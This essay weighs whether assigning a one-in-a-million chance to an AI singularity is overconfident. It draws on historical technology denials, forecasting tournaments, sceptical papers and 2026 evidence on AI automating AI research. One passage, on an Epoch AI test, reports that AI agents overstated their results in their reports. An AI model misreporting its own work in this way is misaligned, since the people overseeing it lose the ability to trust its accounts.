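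Feedback also matters in theory. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews the mathematics of calibration for people whose probabilities are consistent and who revise them by Bayes' theorem. If they learn the outcome of each event before making the next forecast, they should expect to be well calibrated. Without such feedback, they can expect this for a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Someone who makes 20 forecasts that all depend on whether a war breaks out may be wrong about nearly all of them at once. Forecasts about the distant future often have both problems, because the outcomes are many years away and several may depend on the same unknown.

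With some adapting, the techniques taught in training can still help with a very small probability. The wheel for the equivalent bet test would be hard to picture, because a one-in-a-million chance would be a strip one millimetre wide on a wheel one kilometre around. A premortem is easier to use. Someone who dismisses a scenario can imagine that it has happened and ask which step of their argument must have failed. If a plausible answer comes to mind quickly, one in a million was probably too low. But describing how something could happen tends to make it seem more likely, so forecasters should look just as hard for reasons why the scenario would fail even if their argument against it were wrong.

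## How well people have judged which technologies would not arrive

A handful of famous mistakes can't show how often confident denials of future technologies are wrong. Scientists did say that people would not fly and that atoms would never supply power, but some of these denials were more sensible than they sound. People often cite them against anyone who calls a future technology impossible, to imply that such denials have a poor record and that nobody should confidently dismiss a singularity.

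### Three famous denials

In May 1782 the astronomer Jérôme Lalande wrote to the *Journal de Paris* about plans for a flying ship with flapping wings. He said nobody could stay in the air by beating it with wings, and the ship never flew. But he thought it equally impossible to rise by being lighter than air. Eighteen months later, two men flew over Paris in one of the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloons.

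In a 1908 speech in France, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years. The brothers had just had a disappointing season of glider tests. Two years later they flew a powered aeroplane. Wright had badly misjudged how long flight would take, but he hadn't called it impossible, and he kept working on it.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report of the meeting in *Nature*, he warned that hopes of getting power by turning one element into another were "the merest moonshine". Today in Science History reproduces *The Times*' report of the talk, in which he called the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing".

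At the time, physicists were splitting light elements such as lithium by firing protons at them. Each proton that split a lithium nucleus released roughly 25 times the energy it had carried, so about one in 25 would have had to succeed to break even. Fewer than one in a million did. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, considers Rutherford's remark reasonable for proton beams. Rutherford also knew how much energy the nucleus held, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* describes his fear that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. He had some reason to discourage wild hopes, too, since one newspaper, quoted in New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*, announced that splitting the atom might multiply the world's electrical power by 160.

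Rutherford was right about proton beams but wrong if he meant that no other method would work. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and a reaction that releases more neutrons than it uses can keep itself going. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of such a chain reaction soon after reading about the speech, and the first reactor ran in 1942. The physicists in Leicester already knew about neutrons, and the *Nature* report included a prediction that they would prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

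### What a list of mistakes can prove

People who collect wrong predictions that a technology would never arrive rarely collect the correct ones, such as the prediction that a perpetual motion machine won't work. Suppose scientists dismissed 1,000 proposed inventions and ten arrived anyway, an error rate of 1%. If they had dismissed only 20 and the same ten arrived, their error rate would be 50%, but a book about the ten mistakes would read the same.

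A list of inventions that eminent scientists wrongly dismissed can be evidence against extremely small probabilities. If the inventions they flatly dismiss had a one-in-a-million chance of arriving, we would expect ten mistakes only after about ten million dismissals. Eminent scientists have surely made far fewer than that. If they have made 10,000, ten mistakes mean an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The 10,000 is a guess, but the true number would have to be a thousand times larger for the one-in-a-million figure to be right.

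This argument is about how far to trust a flat denial. Lalande, Wright and Rutherford gave no probabilities, so the argument doesn't show how overconfident any of them was.

### Technologies that did not arrive on time

Many predictions that a technology would arrive have also failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) mention the field's early "grand promises" of human-level AI within a few decades, and note that forecasts tend to put it about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them.

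The famous promises are also a biased sample, since many early researchers were more cautious. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and Müller and Bostrom reprint the results. About seven in ten of the answers he plotted put human-level AI 50 years or more away, and about three in ten put it within 20 years.

Some later researchers denied that machines would ever match human intelligence. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people said when they expected machines to first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said "never". A single success would refute the "never" forecast, which can't otherwise be fully confirmed.

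Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013 shows that people can be much less dismissive of a technology when they have to give probabilities. It asked when the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Of the 170 respondents, 28 answered "never" for 90%, but only two did for 10%. The sample probably over-represented people who expected human-level AI, because only 31% of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped organise.

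A list made in advance provides a fairer test of technology forecasts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, although about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener were therefore overconfident that technologies would arrive. They didn't list any technologies that they expected not to arrive, so their list can't show whether overconfidence of that kind is more or less common.

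Recent predictions about AI have a mixed record too. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists the results of the annual report's forecasts for the following year, as graded by the report itself. Of 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, 31 came true, 8 partly did and 20 failed. Most were about unusual events, and according to the report, somebody who predicted nothing unusual would have scored well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions, which, like famous denials, are not a fair sample. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

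None of these records can show whether anyone was well calibrated, because they don't include probabilities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, complain that researchers who forecast human-level AI have too few settled forecasts to check their calibration. Experts' opinions can also change quickly. Between two large surveys a year apart, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

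### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced estimates of extinction risk, as well as probabilities that researchers can now check. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of discussion, and the institute offered incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others improve theirs. The participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

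By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on four AI questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
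| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column. The chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters and 1 in 500 according to the experts, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

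But the outcomes aren't independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. Suppose fast progress would produce all four outcomes and slow progress would produce none, and that the superforecasters had given fast progress a 10% chance and the experts 25%. The four results would then count as a single surprise and favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The strength of the evidence is probably between 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how closely the forecasters thought the outcomes were connected.

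The Olympiad forecast was a bad miss but not a confident dismissal, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. If someone else had given the gold medal one chance in a million, the result would have favoured the superforecasters by 23,000 to 1. The tournament also covered whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

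### Optimism about hydrogen and carbon capture

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where progress was slower than they expected.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes per year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

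The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. People who believe in a technology may be more likely to make a career of it. If so, the experts' better results on AI could owe as much to optimism about their field as to insight. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

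### Simple rules and long-run risks

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

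The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On such questions, a rule can score well even if it would miss every new technology. Suppose a set of 38 yes-or-no questions asks whether various events will happen, and only one does. Giving every event a 0% chance yields an average Brier score of 0.026, and giving every event 10% yields 0.031. Lower scores are better, so the 0% forecaster does better despite having called the event that happened impossible.

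Assuming no change is different from assuming that a trend will continue. In a field that is improving quickly, the trend leads to machines that have never existed. So someone who dismisses a technology because "things usually stay the same" can't cite the success of trend extrapolation unless they show that the trend will fall short of that technology.

The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their worry about long-run risks, and none were statistically significant. There could still be a real connection, because a score based on 38 questions, several of them closely related, is a noisy measure of skill and could hide it. But neither people who dismiss the risks nor people who fear them can say that the better forecasters in this tournament agreed with them.

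### Forecasts of AI since 2025

The institute now follows forecasts about AI more closely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a panel of 339 experts who make new forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the model had solved only 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. Ability therefore improved less than the percentages suggest, but the median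 expert still expected the 33% score about five years too late.

A forecast from spring 2026 went out of date even faster. The panel estimated the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. The median estimates were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was measured at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

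Forecasters were especially slow to expect progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

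The panel's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2040. That forecast allowed for an early success, so the proof doesn't show that it was overconfident. Todd, a panel member, had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and calls his estimate "woefully off". Forecasters had little history to go on, since people had solved just one of the seven problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer raised this, and the superforecaster replied that the question hadn't felt harder than others, but that only the results could show whether it was.

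Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, that experts also underestimated it, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He attributes his own errors partly to not knowing whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, but in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. A forecaster whose median proves too low wasn't overconfident if they also gave a reasonable chance to much higher values.

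Other forecasts of AI were about right or too fast. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey about progress during 2025 was roughly correct on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

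*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, described AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. AI was advancing more slowly than in this scenario, one of the most aggressive made public, but faster than most of the institute's panel had expected.

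Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as much as the experts' average, which rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

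## Whether confident dismissal of a singularity is overconfident

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, published an online calculator to help people decide how much to worry about AI. Users had to pick the chance that dangerous superintelligent machines would exist within a century from a menu ranging from 90% down to 0.01%. Some complained that even the lowest option was far too high. One of them put the chance of human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less", even though human-level AI would be easier to achieve than the superintelligence in the calculator.

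Scott Alexander answered them in *On Overconfidence*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He doubted that anyone was entitled to such a number on such a question. His argument comes down to four premises:

Premise 1: People who claim a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong are in fact wrong about 5% of the time.

The second premise is that anyone who gives human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance expects to be wrong only once in a million similar statements, and that nobody could predict technology that reliably.

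Premise 3: Confident denials that a technology will arrive have a very poor record.

Premise 4: Many experts think that human-level AI is likely this century.

He concludes that people who give it one chance in a million are badly overconfident.

### Checking the premises

Alexander's error rates come from the kind of quiz experiment that Fischhoff and colleagues ran in 1977, but they don't match any single one of those experiments. He says that people who claim a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong are wrong 15% of the time, and that people who claim one in a million are wrong 5% of the time. The 15% fits the first experiment on causes of death, but people in that experiment who gave odds of a million to one were wrong 10% of the time. The 5% is closer to the two later experiments, where the rates at those odds were 4% and 6%. Combining all three experiments gives about 11% at 100,000 to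 one and 7% at a million to one. The 5% figure weakens his case slightly, because it makes the most confident answers look more reliable than they were.

More seriously, these were two-option questions, where a wrong answer always means that the rejected option was true. As Alexander admits, this means the first premise can't settle the matter alone. It shows that feeling sure enough to say "one in a million" is poor evidence that the probability is that low, but it doesn't show what the probability should be.

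Alexander imagines writing a million predictions about the next century's technology, 25 to a page. They would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and the writer would have to expect only one mistake. How hard this is depends on which predictions count as similar. It would be easy if each one said that a different perpetual motion machine won't work. But one of Alexander's own examples, that nobody will find a simple engineering fix for global warming, is much more like a prediction about AI. In both cases, no known physical law rules out the development, and many capable people are working on the problem. An error rate of one in a million for predictions of that kind is very hard to believe.

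Alexander supports the third premise with denials by Lalande, Wright and Rutherford, and with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. He selected three denials that turned out to be mistaken, and Clarke's rule fails for scientists who call perpetual motion impossible. The premise is therefore too strong as he states it, though even a few such mistakes are hard to reconcile with an error rate of one in a million.

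Alexander takes three expert estimates from Müller and Bostrom's survey: a chance of more than 70% that human-level AI arrives within a century, a 50% chance that superintelligence follows, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. He multiplies these to get about 4%. However, he describes the 10% as depending only on human-level AI, in which case the answer would be about 7%. The slip does not affect his dispute with the commenter, who rejected the 70%.

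That survey probably included too many believers, so readers may want to discount it heavily, but that still doesn't bring the probability down to one in a million. If there is only a 1% chance that the experts have good reason for their 70% estimate, that possibility alone adds 0.7% to the total, which is 7,000 times one in a million. To reach the commenter's number, a person would have to be almost certain that the experts' opinion has no value as evidence.

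Alexander also describes routes to human-level AI that his opponents may not have considered. In one, genetic engineering produces people far cleverer than anyone alive, and they solve the problem. If each of these steps has a 1% chance, the route adds 1 in 10,000 to the total probability. In another, most of the difficulty lies in building an AI as clever as a rat, and the rest is just making it bigger. If there is a 10% chance that this is true and a 10% chance that researchers can build the rat-level AI, the route adds 1 in 100.

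He goes too far when he adds that a one-in-a-million estimate commits people to giving each of these theories less than one chance in a million. It commits them only to a tiny chance that all the steps in a theory happen. Someone could think genetic enhancement quite likely and still doubt that the enhanced people would build human-level AI. But if the first step has a 10% chance, the second can have no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of following, and that is a very confident judgement about people who don't exist yet.

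### Tiny probabilities that Alexander accepts

Alexander accepts some very small probabilities. He says a given person has less than one chance in a million of winning the lottery, because he could fill the 27 books with the names of ticket holders, predicting that each would lose, and make about one mistake. He compares this to throwing darts. A thrower needs no skill to be nearly certain of missing the blue part of a target if only a millionth of it is blue, but needs enormous skill if half of it is.

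Alexander gives a similar defence of Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose mathematicians have checked 5,000 great theorems about as thoroughly as this one, have known them for 200 years on average, and have never had to withdraw one. From these million theorem-years without a failure, he infers a failure rate below one in a million per year. The Rule of Three gives a higher 95% upper limit, about three in a million per year, but his estimate is roughly the right size.

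In both cases he has a model, a description of the situation from which the probability follows. He warns that models fail too. Some investment bankers calculated that their trading strategy had one chance in 10^135 of missing its targets in a given year, but it missed them in the financial crisis that began in 2007.

The dispute is therefore about what share of possible futures includes a singularity. The 2015 commenter offered no model in which that share was one in a million. Some sceptics have since made a much more careful case.

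### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts the version of the hypothesis in which AI systems then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Thorstad criticises, had written the speed of this process as a fraction:

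rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of good design work going into the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that work each further unit of intelligence requires. Suppose that a number *I*, starting at 1, measures the system's intelligence. Suppose also that the system does its own design work, so the amount of work grows in proportion to *I*, and that *I* initially rises by 1 unit a year. How *I* grows after that depends on whether improvements get easier or harder.

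| Work needed for each further unit of intelligence | Resulting growth rate | Time until intelligence is 1,000 times its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | *I*² | 1 year |
| Stays the same | *I* | 7 years |
| Rises as the square root of *I* | √*I* | 61 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 1 | 999 years |

Bostrom's fastest model uses the first row, in which *I* becomes infinite after a finite time. He justified it by asking readers to suppose that AI's capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend of chip capacity doubling about every two years. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Intelligence also did not keep pace with the chips. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million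 times in fifty years, and few people would say that computers' intelligence grew by as much.

Other fields give him more reason to expect the lower rows. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains. Bottlenecks can limit progress even more. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

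Thorstad also cites a 1960 model which predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed long before then, and there are now about 8 billion people. The model had fitted past data well, so its failure is a useful warning to anyone extrapolating AI progress.

These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow a thousandfold in a few years, but weaker reasons to doubt a singularity in the broader sense of technical progress becoming far faster. If the nine-tenths in Thorstad's bottleneck example applied to AI research, the research could still go ten times as fast, and few people living through that would think the sceptics had been right. Diminishing returns may also take effect late. In the table, the first and fourth rows are nearly the same for the first month or two.

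Thorstad doesn't give a probability, but he thinks it appropriate to place "low credence" in the singularity hypothesis until its defenders produce strong evidence. He says his arguments don't show that a singularity is physically impossible. They also couldn't, on their own, justify a probability as low as one in a million. Suppose a reader is 95% sure the arguments are right, and would give a singularity a 10% chance if they were wrong. The overall probability is then at least 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. The same calculation limits how low a probability any possibly flawed argument can justify.

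### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to giving policymakers such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI. The first is to count past cases, but nothing similar enough has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for large asteroids by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed, but nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

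They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't make the numbers credible. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. Telling with 95% confidence which forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

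These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck obscures the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with the logarithmic score. But only about a thousand of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, and almost none would concern events with a probability near one in a million, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main point still holds.

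They suspect that published estimates of the risk are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also gives undecided forecasters a reason to choose the higher number.

All this is as much a reason to distrust an estimate of one in a million as an estimate of 10%. A forecaster with no reference class, theory or relevant record cannot know that the risk is tiny. The weakest position is to call these probabilities meaningless and then act as though the probability were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that mistake in principle, since they allow for "unknown unknowns", though they clearly lean towards the low end.

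### Low estimates from careful sceptics

The best evidence of what well-informed sceptics believe comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the graph.

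To explain the disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together people who disagreed even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

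The worried experts and the sceptics understood each other well, but their views hardly converged. The worried experts were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

The 0.12% does not support dismissing a singularity, because it measures something else. The same sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. The 2015 commenter gave a similar event a one-in-a-million chance. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The sceptics mostly expected AI to become very powerful, but slowly enough for people to cope.

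Even for catastrophe, the sceptics' figure of 0.12% is 1,200 times one in a million. In base-10 log odds, the sceptics were at −2.9, the worried group was at −0.6, and one in a million is −6, so the sceptics were closer to the worried group than to one in a million. Several sceptics considered their own numbers worryingly high, and one wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

Their estimate also makes it somewhat harder to defend a very low probability of a singularity. If only a tenth of the 0.12% involves a singularity, then a singularity must have a chance of at least 0.012%, or about 1 in 8,000. The chance would be much higher if most singularities didn't end in catastrophe. A sceptic could avoid this conclusion by arguing that AI would cause nearly all such catastrophes in other ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

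### Three steps to a singularity

An AI-driven singularity can be divided into three steps: AI reaches roughly human level, it takes over AI research, and the resulting improvements speed up further improvements. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The rows illustrate what different opinions imply and are not forecasts.

| Human-level AI by 2100 | AI then automates AI research | Progress then keeps accelerating | Singularity |
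|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 1 in 400 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in a million |

To reach a probability of one in a million, a person has to be very pessimistic about all three steps or extremely pessimistic about one. Someone who accepts the sceptics' 90% for the first step and an even chance for the second must give the third a probability of about 1 in 450,000. The table's totals can also be too low, because AI might automate AI research before it matches people at everything else, in which case a low number in the first column would not limit the total.

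METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), this length rose more than a thousandfold in four years, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in 2026. Thorstad had challenged supporters of the singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and task length is the best candidate so far. However, a twelve-hour task isn't obviously a thousand times more demanding than a half-minute one, and the tasks have clear criteria for success, which much human work lacks. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

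Forecasters' recent record shows that this step has gone much better than most people expected, and the 2015 commenter's estimate looks worst here.

The evidence on automated AI research is mixed. The British government's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* that AI systems now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, but that people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model by itself, on fairly vague instructions. Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human help, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

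The clearest negative result comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of whether AI agents can invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The researchers chose a method the AI models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents overstated their results in their reports.

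This was only one method, and it was hard to match because the human researchers had published a success, while most ideas that people try presumably fail too. But a second test supports the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

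Companies' own assessments are open to dispute. Google reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model has not reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at roughly 31%. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of July 2026 may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A 31% chance within about a year is far from certain, but anyone who takes that estimate seriously cannot give this step only a 1% chance by 2100.

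*Accelerating feedback.* METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI was adding about 0.7 years of progress, at the old pace, every year.

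The estimate is shaky. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

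A singularity requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, so a doubling of the pace isn't a singularity, even if the estimate is right. Steam engines and computers also sped up the work of designing better ones. A single doubling could happen even if improvements kept getting harder, as in the third row of the table of growth rates, where a thousandfold gain takes 61 years. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts a little against Thorstad's argument, but he was writing about growth over many orders of magnitude, which may hit obstacles that nobody can see yet. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), experts still disagreed about how far the automation could go.

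A sceptic can therefore most reasonably give a low probability to this third step. One per cent seems defensible for someone who finds Thorstad persuasive, but one in 450,000 doesn't, because justifying it would take a well-tested theory of how AI progress slows down, and no such theory exists.

### From one in a million to 10%

Suppose someone who gives a singularity one chance in a million wonders what it would take to bring them to 10%. One in a million is odds of 1 to 999,999, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence must multiply the odds by

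(1/9) / (1/999,999) ≈ 111,000.

The person must therefore see evidence that is about 110,000 times as likely if a singularity is coming as if it isn't. Five independent findings, each ten times as likely if a singularity is coming, would almost be enough. If each finding were only three times as likely, the person would need eleven.

METR estimates that progress has doubled in pace. We should expect a speed-up like this before a singularity, but we might see one anyway, since temporary speed-ups are common in young technologies. Suppose the speed-up is three times as likely if a singularity is coming as it is otherwise. Then someone who gave a singularity a 10% chance should move to 25%, while someone who gave it a one in a million chance should move only to three in a million.

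An unjustified tiny probability does so much harm because a person who starts with one can respond to every piece of evidence in the right direction and by the right factor, yet still dismiss the scenario for decades and feel that they are just being calm about the news.

We can test whether someone sincerely holds a very low estimate of the probability of a singularity by asking how likely they are to change their mind. Under Bayes' theorem, a person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. If their estimate is one in a million now, the chance that evidence will ever raise it to 10% can be no more than 1 in 100,000. Someone who sees a 1% chance that next year's AI systems will raise their estimate to 10% should already give a singularity a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

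### People who are nearly certain it will come

The objections to giving a singularity by 2100 a probability of one in a million apply equally to a probability of 999,999 in a million. Someone that sure it will happen needs an equally strong reason, and the quiz results are as much a reason to distrust certainty that something will happen as certainty that it won't.

Overconfidence also occurs in the opposite direction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI in the 2022 tournament made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when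 the risk of embarrassment is far off. The sceptics' views barely moved either, so the explanation may also apply to them.

Vivid detail can make both predictions of disaster and reassurances seem more probable than they are. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes an experiment in which professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union than to the break alone. Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, points out that detailed reassurances have the same fault as detailed stories of doom. If a reassurance depends on five separate claims all being true, one false claim may be enough to make the danger real.

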